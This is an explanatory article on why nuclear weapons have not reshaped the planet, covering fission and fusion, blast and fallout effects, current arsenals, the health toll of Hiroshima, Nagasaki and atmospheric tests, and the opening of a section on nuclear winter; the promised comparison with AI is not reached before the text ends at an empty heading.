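# Why nuclear weapons have not reshaped the planet, and how AI compares

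## What nuclear weapons are, and how many there are

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or missile warhead that gets its explosive energy from the nuclei of atoms, rather than from the much weaker bonds between atoms, as chemical explosives such as TNT do. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped one on Hiroshima, Japan, on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Nobody has exploded one in war since, although nine states now own about 12,000 of them.

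### Fission and fusion

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron (one of the uncharged particles in nuclei) strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. These split further nuclei, and in a large enough lump of material the splittings multiply until the lump blows itself apart. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for this, so a bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, which reactors produce. Both are called fissile material. The energy is released in less than a millionth of a second, according to *Effects of nuclear explosions* (2026), a set of physics lectures from the University of Illinois. A weapon's yield is the energy of its explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton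 is a million tons. The lectures put the yields of fission weapons between a few kilotons and a few hundred kilotons.

Fusion joins light nuclei, in practice heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium, which releases energy. The nuclei join only at temperatures of many millions of degrees, and in a weapon only a fission explosion produces that much heat. A fusion weapon, also called a thermonuclear weapon or hydrogen bomb, therefore contains a fission bomb to set off the fusion. Yields usually range from about a hundred kilotons to a few megatons, but there is no obvious physical limit, because designers can add more fuel.

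Splitting every atom in two ounces (57 grams) of uranium would release as much energy as 1,000 tons (one kiloton) of TNT, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2021). At that rate, a kilogram of uranium would release between 17 and 18 kilotons, more than 17 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Real bombs fly apart before all their material splits, but the 15-kiloton bomb that destroyed Hiroshima split less than one kilogram of uranium.

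Most warheads in service today are several times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, lists the yields of the main American, Russian, British and French types. The most numerous American warhead, carried by submarines, yields 90 kilotons. British and Russian submarine warheads yield about 100 kilotons and French ones 150, while the most common Russian land-based missile carries 250-kiloton warheads. A typical modern warhead therefore yields roughly 100 kilotons, six or seven times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, though that figure is low for land-based missiles. China does not publish its yields, but Kristensen and Korda think most of its newer long-range warheads are in the hundreds of kilotons. They find no public evidence that India has fielded a two-stage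 thermonuclear weapon, and its 1998 tests reached 12 kilotons at most. The largest bomb ever tested was a Soviet one that exploded over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in October 1961 and yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

### What one warhead does

According to the Illinois figures, about 80 per cent of the energy is initially in X-rays, 15 per cent in the heat of the vaporised weapon and 5 per cent in nuclear radiation. The surrounding air absorbs the X-rays and turns into a fireball. The fireball's light burns people and starts fires, and the fireball also pushes the air outward in a blast wave.

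Starr, Eden and Postol (2015), in *What would happen if an 800-kiloton nuclear warhead detonated above midtown Manhattan?*, traced these effects outward from one large Russian warhead detonated a little over a mile (about 1.7 kilometres) above New York. Such warheads are now a minority. Starr and colleagues counted about 700 in 2015, whereas Kristensen and Korda's tables for 2026 show 68 at 800 kilotons and another 400 somewhere between 500 and 800. The case is still useful because it gives distances for both blast and heat.

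The blast comes second and causes the most familiar damage. Three miles (4.8 kilometres) from the point below the explosion, the blast wave arrives 12 to 14 seconds after the flash, with winds of 200 to 300 miles an hour. It destroys houses and heavily damages or destroys tall buildings. A circle of that radius covers about 73 square kilometres. At a little over five miles, solid buildings remain standing but lose their windows and many interior walls. Windows still break at nine miles.

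Heat reaches further, causing third-degree burns on the bare skin of anyone in direct view of the fireball six to seven miles (10 to 11 kilometres) away. The area exposed is roughly 300 to 400 square kilometres, minus any parts shaded by buildings and hills. Starr and colleagues expect the separate fires to merge within tens of minutes into a firestorm, a single mass fire that sucks in air from all sides at hurricane speed. It would cover 230 to 389 square kilometres, burn for three to six hours at average air temperatures above 200 °C, and leave no survivors inside.

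FEMA, by contrast, considers a firestorm unlikely in a modern American city because of how such cities are built, though its guidance acknowledges that fires from nuclear explosions "are not well understood". FEMA's scenarios stop at 100 kilotons, an eighth of the Manhattan yield, so the two accounts describe somewhat different events. No one can settle the question by experiment. Hiroshima did burn in a firestorm, but it was largely a city of wood. If Starr and colleagues are right, the area of near-total death is three to five times the area in which blast destroys houses. How fiercely cities burn also determines how much soot rises from them, and therefore the risk of nuclear winter, a global cooling.

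Radiation has the shortest reach of the three, at least in the first minute. Air absorbs gamma rays and neutrons, and for the yields it considers, FEMA expects them to cause few casualties beyond about a mile, which covers an area of about 8 square kilometres. A bigger bomb extends this range only a little. For the American B83, a bomb of about 1.2 megatons, the Guardian's *Just one nuke, and the damage it would do* says radiation could kill up to 90 per cent of people within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. The same bomb destroys sturdy concrete buildings out to that distance, so the blast or heat would kill most of the people who would otherwise die from the radiation. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a scientific review from the 1980s, likewise notes that people close enough to receive a lethal dose in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were more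 likely to die outright from blast or heat.

Fallout depends on the height of the burst. If the fireball touches the ground, it sweeps up thousands of tons of soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the weapon and falls downwind over the next hours. FEMA puts the dangerous zone at tens of miles long, shrinking to perhaps a mile or two within a day as the radioactivity decays. If the weapon explodes high enough to keep the fireball off the ground, it produces little local fallout but spreads blast and fire over a wider area. An attacker would choose an air burst to wreck a city, but would have to burst the weapon low to destroy a buried missile silo, exposing people downwind to fallout.

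The area a nuclear weapon damages grows more slowly than its yield. Blast energy spreads through a volume of air, so the radius of a given level of damage rises roughly with the cube root of the yield, and the area with the yield to the power of two-thirds. FEMA's figures closely follow this rule, with moderate damage (wrecked interiors, most wooden houses destroyed) reaching about half a mile for 1 kiloton, one mile for 10 kilotons and two and a quarter miles for 100 kilotons. Ten 100-kiloton warheads thus cover a little more than twice the area of a single one-megaton warhead with the same total energy. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb had 500 times the yield of a typical modern warhead but only about eight times its blast radius, which is one reason giant bombs made poor weapons.

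At the small end, CDC's *IND Detonation Predicted Damage Response and Dangerous Fallout Zones*, a planning map from the US public health agency, puts severe damage from a 10-kiloton ground burst at 3.2 square kilometres and light damage out to a circle of 55.7 square kilometres. The number of deaths depends on how many people are in those areas. *Humanitarian impacts from a single nuclear weapon detonation on Manchester*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a ban, estimated more than 81,000 dead and 212,000 injured from 100 kilotons. The Illinois lectures give a figure of over 100,000 dead from 10 kilotons in a major city. Article 36 describes its assumptions as conservative, and population density differs greatly between cities, so no single figure for deaths per warhead is very reliable. A reasonable range for a typical warhead on a large city is tens of thousands to hundreds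 of thousands of deaths.

### The arsenals

Around 1986 the world held roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 in January 2026, including 2,442 that are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those are deployed, meaning they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these are Russian or American, and a few are French or British.

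| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
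| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

These estimates vary in quality. Kristensen and Korda base them on what states disclose, satellite images, and the amount of fissile material each country has probably made. The Chinese and Indian figures for deployed warheads are especially uncertain. North Korea may have enough material for 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60. Israel does not admit to having any. The American and Russian figures used to be based partly on declarations under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range forces, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

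The causes of the fall from 70,000 warheads belong with the military reasons for restraint, but the fall is nearly over. The world total still drops each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their count for Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will probably start to rise in the coming years. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

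Today's arsenal is smaller than that of 1986 but still enormous. If 2,100 warheads on alert have an average yield of 100 kilotons, which is probably too low, together they hold 210 megatons, 14,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule, they could wreck about 7,000 times as much ground as that bomb, if their blast areas did not overlap. Russia's land-based missiles could reach the United States in less than 30 minutes, according to Starr and colleagues.

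### The puzzle

A civilisation-scale impact is an effect large enough to change how or whether most people live, or the state of the biosphere as a whole. The destruction of two cities in 1945, terrible as it was, falls short of that. So does the influence of nuclear weapons on alliances and military budgets, which has been large but has left most people's daily lives much as they would have been. Non-use is the absence of any nuclear explosion in war since 9 August 1945. Tests do not count as use, although states have carried out a great many and the fallout has killed people. Threats do not count either, although a government that makes them is plainly using its arsenal in some sense.

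Since at least the 1960s, Washington and Moscow have each been able to destroy the other's cities within hours. Seven more states have built nuclear weapons, and several of the nine have fought wars, some of which they lost. Yet no one has used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 81 years, and the weapons have not had the civilisation-scale impact they could have, a gap few other technologies match.

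There are four current explanations for why nuclear weapons have not reshaped the planet, and more than one may be true. Deterrence theorists argue that a government will not attack if it expects to lose more from a nuclear reply than it could gain from the attack. Others point to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong or unthinkable whatever the military gain. A third explanation is that other weapons can do most of the same military jobs more cheaply, and that few states have been both able and willing to build nuclear weapons. The fourth is luck, since errors, accidents and misjudgements have raised the chance of nuclear use several times, and any of those incidents might have ended differently.

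## What nuclear weapons have done to people and the living world

Nuclear weapons killed about 110,000 to 214,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Since then they have harmed people mainly through radioactivity from tests and from the factories that make bomb material. The worldwide death toll from test fallout is much less certain than the wartime toll. It could be close to zero or several million over thousands of years. Nobody can observe these deaths, so every estimate comes from multiplying a tiny dose by a very large number of people.

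### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The atomic bombings had killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki by the end of December 1945, according to the cities' own figures, cited in *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025). Published estimates differ by a factor of about two, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) found in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*. In a longer article, excerpted in Bunk's *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Wellerstein describes a cluster of low estimates, dating back to the 1940s, of around 70,000 dead in Hiroshima, and a cluster of high estimates close to the cities' figures. The low estimate for Nagasaki is about 39,000, according to History Hit's *How Many People Died in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings?*.

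The main reason for the gap is that nobody knows exactly how many people were in the cities. The bombs also destroyed many bodies, along with the offices that would have counted the dead. Hiroshima's figure of 140,000, plus or minus 10,000, dates from 1976, when the city needed an estimate for an appeal to the United Nations (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Why don’t we know the exact death toll from the bombing?*). Thousands of family registers had been lost by then, and privacy rules still restrict access to most military records. Satoru Ubuki, who took part in the 1976 research, told the center that the method was controversial but that nobody had found a better one. The toll also depends on the cut-off date. History Hit cites a 1998 count of 202,118 registered deaths from the Hiroshima bomb, which includes people who died after 1945.

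Nagasaki lost fewer people than Hiroshima, although its bomb was more powerful. Hiroshima lies on a flat river delta, while mountain ridges around the Urakami valley shielded part of Nagasaki, according to UCLA's *Children of the Atomic Bomb*, the memoir of an American physician who studied the survivors.

The fate of the survivors is much better documented. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which Japan and the United States fund equally, runs the Life Span Study of about 120,000 people. Most were in the cities when the bombs fell, and the rest serve as a comparison group. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person was, what stood between them and the explosion, and whether they were sitting or standing. They have lost track of only 0.07 per cent of the group.

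The study measures dose in grays, which express the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. The sievert, the other common unit, adjusts that energy for how much biological damage the type of radiation does. For gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert. Several grays received within a short time can kill within weeks, but 80 per cent of the people in the study received under a tenth of a gray, and only 2 per cent received one gray or more.

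Excess deaths from leukaemia appeared about two years after the bombings and peaked after six to eight years. Solid cancers, meaning tumours of organs such as the lung, stomach and breast, began to exceed the normal rate after about ten years and still do. Kamiya and colleagues report that someone who received one gray at the age of 30 has a 42 per cent higher risk of dying of a solid cancer at 70 than they would otherwise have. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects*, a review of low-dose research, gives a similar figure of 50 per cent for one gray and a fourfold risk of death from leukaemia. For solid cancers as a group, risk rises roughly in a straight line with dose, so the four fifths of the study group who received under a tenth of a gray would have a solid cancer death rate no more than about 4 per cent above normal. The bombs raised the survivors'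 long-term cancer risk, but most of the people they killed died in 1945.

The foundation has also followed about 77,000 children whom survivors conceived after the bombings. It has found no increase in cancer, in deaths from other diseases, or in common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and no sign of inherited damage to DNA. But among children who were already in the womb during the bombings, doses between the eighth and twenty-fifth weeks of pregnancy raised the risk of intellectual disability. In the most sensitive weeks, a dose of one gray raised the rate of severe disability from about 1% to about 40%, according to *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study for the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid.

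Casey-Maslen and Østern also say that researchers have recorded genetic damage across generations. The Japanese evidence does not support this for humans, though it cannot exclude a small effect. The US National Academies estimate that each sievert of parental exposure causes genetic disease in an extra 0.3 to 0.47 per cent of first-generation children. If the parents had averaged a tenth of a sievert, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be about 30 extra cases among 77,000 children, too few to notice. The children now average 63 years old and are only now reaching the age when most chronic disease appears.

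The study began in 1950, so it misses anyone who died in the first five years. It also leaves out the radiation from fallout and from soil that the bombs made radioactive. Kamiya and colleagues think this residual radiation was small. Relief workers who spent a week in Hiroshima from the day after the bombing received about 13 millisieverts on average. Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, they analysed 43,056 Hiroshima survivors by district, found more cancer deaths to the west of the explosion, and inferred residual doses above two sieverts for men there. *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, a commentary on their work, notes that this is about a hundred times the established estimate of 20 to 30 milligrays. The excess of cancer deaths in the west is well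 known, but such a large revision to the doses would need support from physical measurements as well as death records. It would also call into question the estimates of radiation risk that regulators everywhere take largely from this study.

### The tests

States have exploded about a thousand times as many nuclear devices in tests as in war. Casey-Maslen and Østern count 2,069 tests between 1945 and 2017, involving 2,425 devices. The United States carried out 1,054 of the tests and the Soviet Union 715. The total depends a little on definitions, since it includes explosions for civil engineering, safety trials that sometimes produced no nuclear yield, and a probable but unconfirmed Israeli test over the southern Indian Ocean in 1979.

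About three quarters of nuclear tests took place underground, but the rest did most of the damage. These 541 tests, classed as atmospheric although some were under water or in space, had a combined yield of about 440 megatons. All nuclear explosions, including the two wartime bombs, total about 530 megatons, more than 35,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR 2000, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*) found that 25 tests of about four megatons or more accounted for nearly two thirds of the atmospheric yield. In 1961 and 1962 alone, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 264 megatons.

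The largest explosions also spread their debris furthest. A small bomb leaves most of its radioactive material in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out within weeks. A multi-megaton bomb lifts material into the stratosphere, where it can stay for a year or two and travel round the world before it comes down. UNSCEAR estimates that fission, the process that creates most fallout, produced 189 megatons of the tests' energy. Debris from about 160 of those megatons spread around the world, and the rest fell near the test sites or a few thousand kilometres downwind.

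The average person's radiation dose from nuclear tests was small. It peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, compared with about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays, and had dropped below 0.006 by the 1990s. It fell mostly because countries signed a treaty against atmospheric tests in 1963, although France continued to test in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980.

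### The worldwide toll of fallout

Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, was among the scientists who estimated the long-term toll of nuclear tests while they were still going on. In the late 1950s the American physicist Edward Teller was promoting "clean" bombs that would get almost all their energy from fusion and leave hardly any fallout. The Soviet physicist O.I. Leipunskii pointed out a flaw in this idea in December 1957, and Sakharov took it up six months later. Fusion releases large numbers of neutrons, which can turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Half of the carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years. Until it decays, it behaves like other carbon, so plants absorb it as carbon dioxide and people eat the plants.

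In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) retraces Sakharov's 1958 calculation. Sakharov assumed 50 megatons of atmospheric tests and a future population of 30 billion. He concluded that carbon-14 would at first make about 40 people a year seriously ill, and that this number would fall as the carbon decayed. Multiplying 40 cases a year by the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom, about 8,200 years, gives Sakharov's total of roughly 330,000. The tests eventually reached 440 megatons, 8.8 times Sakharov's figure, so the same method gives about three million cases.

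Von Hippel then repeats the estimate with modern numbers. The calculation starts from the collective dose, the sum of every exposed person's dose. If a million people receive one millisievert each, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. UNSCEAR puts the collective dose from bomb carbon-14 at 26 million person-sieverts, adding up the doses to all future generations and assuming a world population of ten billion. People will receive about 90 per cent of it after 2050.

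The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that each person-sievert causes between 0.05 and 0.20 cancers. At that rate, the 26 million person-sieverts from bomb carbon would cause between 1.3 million and 5.2 million cancers over several thousand years. Roughly half of such cancers are fatal, so between 650,000 and 2.6 million people would die. Shorter-lived fallout, mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90, adds about four million person-sieverts, most of which people have already received. Including it raises the range to between about 750,000 and three million deaths.

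Casey-Maslen and Østern estimate that nuclear tests will cause at least two million cancer deaths, and that a quarter of these have already happened. They draw on two older calculations. In 1991, a joint commission of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated 430,000 deaths from radiation doses received up to 2000, and 2.4 million in the long run. Later that decade, SCOPE estimated 1.5 million deaths over 10,000 years in a volume on nuclear tests, which Casey-Maslen and Østern extend to about two million over all time.

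| Estimate | Collective dose, million person-sieverts | Harm over thousands of years |
|---|---|---|
| Sakharov's method, scaled to 440 megatons | about 50 (implied) | 3 million serious illnesses |
| Von Hippel, carbon-14 only | 26 | 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers, about half fatal |
| 1991 physicians' commission | 30 | 2.4 million cancer deaths |
| Casey-Maslen and Østern | 30 | at least 2 million cancer deaths |

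The modern figures agree well, but they are not independent. They all use UNSCEAR's collective doses and risk factors from the same American series of reports, so a mistake in either would affect them all. Their match with Sakharov's figure is partly luck, because a population assumption three times as large offset a lower risk of cancer per sievert.

The most important shared assumption is the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is completely safe. Without it, nobody could calculate deaths by adding up billions of tiny doses. Dividing 26 million person-sieverts among ten billion people gives 2.6 millisieverts each, spread over thousands of years. Averaged over carbon-14's mean life, that is about 0.3 microsieverts a year, less than a seven-thousandth of what people receive from natural sources.

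Evidence for the model has grown stronger at low doses, though these are still much higher than the doses from bomb carbon. A study of 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found extra cancers at an average total dose of 17.7 millisieverts. An Australian study of 680,000 young people who had CT scans found 24 per cent more cancer in the decade after a single scan of about 4.5 millisieverts, although doctors may have scanned some of them because they were already ill. Casey-Maslen and Østern regard the case against a safe threshold as conclusive, and think the risk per unit of dose may be higher at low doses. But a lifetime's dose from bomb carbon, at the long-run average, is around 0.025 millisieverts, less than a hundredth of the dose from one of those scans. No study of people has tested the model at doses that low. If the risk falls towards zero faster than the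 model predicts somewhere below a millisievert, most of the projected deaths will never happen.

The other assumptions concern the distant future, and nobody knows how many people will be alive in the year 6000 or whether cancer will still kill half of those who get it. Burning fossil fuels also dilutes the carbon-14 in the air by adding carbon that contains none, an effect that UNSCEAR's 26 million does not include. Carbon dioxide in the air rose by 30 per cent between 1958 and 2020, mostly because of fossil fuels, and von Hippel says the dose has fallen in proportion.

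Casey-Maslen and Østern add a similar number of deaths from diseases of the heart and blood vessels. Tilman Ruff, a physician who wrote their chapter on health, specifies heart attacks and strokes in Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*. This estimate is less certain than the one for cancer. Ruff relies on recent reviews that found extra deaths from circulatory disease at low doses of radiation. Among the Japanese survivors, however, Kamiya and colleagues report more deaths from heart failure and some other heart diseases but no significant link between radiation and heart attacks.

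Nobody will ever be able to count the cancers that fallout may cause. Von Hippel's range of 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers over 8,200 years averages about 160 to 630 a year. The International Agency for Research on Cancer counted nearly 20 million new cases worldwide in 2022, and that number changes by far more than 630 from year to year as populations age and smoking habits shift. A cancer caused by fallout also looks like any other under the microscope, so the victims, if they exist, will not know what made them ill. Von Hippel considers their suffering no less real for that, and Sakharov took personal responsibility for it.

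### Where the harm was concentrated

The evidence from near the test sites and weapons factories depends much less on extrapolation, because some people there received doses in the range where the Japanese study directly measured extra cancers. A few received enough radiation to make them ill within hours.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls, between 1946 and 1958. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025), a report funded by Greenpeace Germany, puts their combined yield at 108.5 megatons, equivalent to exploding one Hiroshima bomb every day for 20 years. The worst test was Bravo, a 15-megaton explosion on Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. At midnight before the test, forecasters reported winds blowing towards the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, about 180 kilometres away. The commanders judged the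 winds too slow to matter and went ahead.

Fallout reached Rongelap within hours. Children played with the white powder and rubbed it into their hair. American forces took more than two days to evacuate the atoll. By then, its people had received an average of 1.9 sieverts from radiation outside the body alone. Without intensive care, a dose of between 3.2 and 4.5 grays kills about half of those who receive it. Two thirds of the islanders felt sick for two days. Many later developed thyroid tumours, because the thyroid gland collects radioactive iodine, and one died of leukaemia. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose 23 crew members received between 1.7 and 6 sieverts. One of them died seven months later. During 1954, Japanese inspectors found 457 tons of tuna contaminated above the national limit.

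Estimates of the extra cancers among the roughly 14,000 Marshallese of the 1950s vary widely, mostly because nobody measured radiation doses properly at the time and researchers had to reconstruct them. The US National Cancer Institute predicted 500 in 2004, an increase of about 9 per cent. A government-sponsored study in 2010 lowered the number to 170. Consultants at Sanford Cohen & Associates, working independently of the government, calculated doses for the atoll of Utrik that were 4.5 to 17 times as high as an earlier official estimate, which they argued had ignored radiation from the passing cloud and from fallout on people's skin. Makhijani thinks the higher doses fit the higher cancer estimate better. In proportion to population, even 170 extra cancers would be equivalent to two million in the United States of the 1950s.

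Marshallese women have also described many miscarriages, stillbirths and severe birth defects. The anthropologist Glenn Alcalay surveyed ten atolls and found that women on Rongelap reported an average of about 0.07 miscarriages or stillbirths before 1951 and about one from 1952 onwards. The increase was smaller on the more distant southern atolls, as expected if fallout were the cause. But the survey relied on memory, and the later period gave women more years in which to lose a pregnancy. Makhijani considers a link to radiation plausible but says that no firm conclusion is possible, largely because no government ever studied the question systematically.

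The Soviet Union conducted 456 nuclear tests at a site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. According to figures that UNSCEAR cites, four tests between 1949 and 1956 caused 85 per cent of the collective dose in the surrounding districts. Accumulated doses there ranged from 0.04 to 2.4 sieverts. The collective dose across ten districts was 3,000 to 4,000 person-sieverts, which implies between 150 and 800 cancers at the National Academies' rates. In Russia's neighbouring Altai region, one study found a collective dose more than ten times as high, spread over 1.9 million people. UNSCEAR treats both sets of numbers with caution because studies of the same places have produced conflicting results.

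Making the weapons did harm as well. The Mayak complex in the southern Urals began producing plutonium for Soviet bombs in 1948. From 1949 to 1956 it discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River. People in the villages downstream drank the water, fished in the river, and watered their animals there. Their collective dose was about 6,200 person-sieverts, which at the same rates would cause about 300 to 1,200 cancers. In September 1957 the cooling of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded, contaminating 23,000 square kilometres where 273,000 people lived. The authorities moved the most exposed villagers out within ten days, but took another 18 months to move the rest of the 10,000 or so from the worst areas. Ten years later a dry spell lowered the level of Lake Karachay, where Mayak dumped waste, and wind carried radioactive mud up to 75 kilometres.

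These communities received well under 1 per cent of the worldwide collective dose, but their individual risks were far above the world average. By the National Academies' figures, a dose of 1.9 sieverts adds between 10 and 38 percentage points to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. The world average dose from all tests, summed over all time, is 3.5 millisieverts, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the people who received high doses had no say in the tests. Casey-Maslen and Østern point out that all nine states with atmospheric test sites on their territory used land that indigenous peoples had never ceded. Compensation has been uneven. Only two of the 1,026 successful claims under a French law of 2010 came from Algeria, where France carried out its first tests.

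### What the arsenals have cost

For most people in the nuclear-armed states, the most tangible effect of the weapons has probably been on their taxes. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. That was close to 30 per cent of all its military spending. Most of the nuclear spending paid for the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry the warheads, and only about 7 per cent went to building the warheads themselves.

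The nine nuclear-armed states spent about 100 billion dollars on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and the United States accounted for more than half. This was roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output. It is hard to tell from the total how governments would otherwise have used the money, which might have gone to schools in some countries and to more tanks in others.

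### Traces in the biosphere

The tests left traces across the whole planet that sensitive instruments can detect. In the early 1960s they nearly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere, though they added only about 2 per cent to all the natural carbon-14 on Earth. The surplus has since moved into the oceans, soils and living things, including everyone alive today. Plutonium is a clearer marker, because almost none occurs naturally and its main form in fallout has a half-life of about 24,000 years. It lies in lake beds, ice and soil around the world, in a layer that begins abruptly in the early 1950s.

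For that reason, the Anthropocene Working Group, a group of geologists, proposed in 2023 to use plutonium to mark the start of a new epoch in 1952. The new epoch would follow the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago, and its reference point would be the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. In March 2024 a subcommission of the International Commission on Stratigraphy rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four, and its parent body upheld the result. Opponents accepted that the plutonium was there, but objected mainly that people had been altering the planet for thousands of years, through farming, deforestation and later industry, and that a start date in living memory would leave most of this out. Supporters valued the fallout as a convenient timestamp for the rapid growth in population, industry and energy use that happened at the same time, and had not argued that the fallout itself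 transformed the Earth.

Some land remains unusable. The people of Bikini and Rongelap are still in exile, and attempts to resettle both atolls have failed. UNSCEAR estimated that someone living on Bikini and eating only local food would receive about 15 millisieverts a year, while the usual limit for the public is 1. Permanent residents at the worst spots on the Semipalatinsk site would receive about 100 millisieverts a year. On Enewetak, the other Marshallese test atoll, American crews buried contaminated soil in an unlined bomb crater and covered it with a concrete dome. The dome now has cracks, although the US Department of Energy considers it safe. Makhijani notes that the dome holds only about a quarter of a kilogram of plutonium, while some 30 kilograms lie in the lagoon. These places matter enormously to the people who lost them, but together they cover a tiny part of the Earth. Even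 the 1957 Mayak explosion contaminated less than 0.02 per cent of the world's land, much of that area only lightly.

Wildlife at Bikini has recovered better than the human community. *Bikini Atoll coral biodiversity resilience five decades after nuclear testing* (Richards, Beger and colleagues, 2008) compares a 2002 survey of the reefs with records from before the tests. The survey found 183 species of coral, more than the earlier records listed, though 42 of the original species were missing. Some of those may have been overlooked or renamed, but about 28 seem to have disappeared from the atoll. It probably helped that almost nobody has fished or built there for decades.

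Radiation may still harm animals and plants where the number of species has recovered, because a population can grow while many of its members are in poor health. Casey-Maslen and Østern cite studies around the damaged reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima that found genetic damage, smaller brains and lower fertility in many species, with more harm where contamination was greater. They also complain that UNSCEAR has ignored or dismissed this work. Neither the recovery nor the harm suggests that tests have altered ecosystems far from where the bombs exploded.

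Fossil fuels have changed the biosphere's carbon far more than bombs have. According to von Hippel, they have already diluted natural carbon-14 by more than ten times as much as nuclear tests increased it. This dilution is only a side effect of emissions that are warming the whole planet.

The human toll is also small compared with other global causes of death. The high estimate for the two bombings, plus half a million cancer deaths from fallout so far and as many again from heart disease and strokes, comes to about 1.2 million deaths in 81 years. If very low doses of radiation are harmless, the total may be only a little above the toll of the bombings. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, or about 1.2 million every nine weeks.

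## What a large nuclear war would do

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably kill tens to hundreds of millions of people within days. If burning cities sent enough soot high into the atmosphere, the soot could also dim the sun for years and starve billions more, many in countries that took no part. The number of immediate deaths depends mostly on how many warheads hit cities. The size of the famine also depends on how fiercely modern cities burn and whether countries keep trading food, and both are very uncertain.

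Nuclear winter requires a chain of events. Warheads set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot, also called black carbon. Heat carries the soot towards the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which begins about 11 kilometres above northern Germany and 16 to 19 kilometres above India. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower air, as it does fallout, but soot in the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The land cools, harvests fail and people go hungry.

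### The original warning

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the paper in *Science* that gave nuclear winter its name. Their main case was a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers. They calculated that smoke from wars of about that size would cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They also calculated that 100 megatons might cause months of frost if the warheads hit major cities.

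Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans, so it exaggerated the cold. Larger studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme freezing but still a planetary catastrophe, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025). Some researchers began to speak of a nuclear "fall" instead of a winter. Interest faded after the Cold War, then revived in 2007, when Robock, Oman and colleagues used a modern climate model in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* to argue that even 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the planet for years.

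### Warheads and targets

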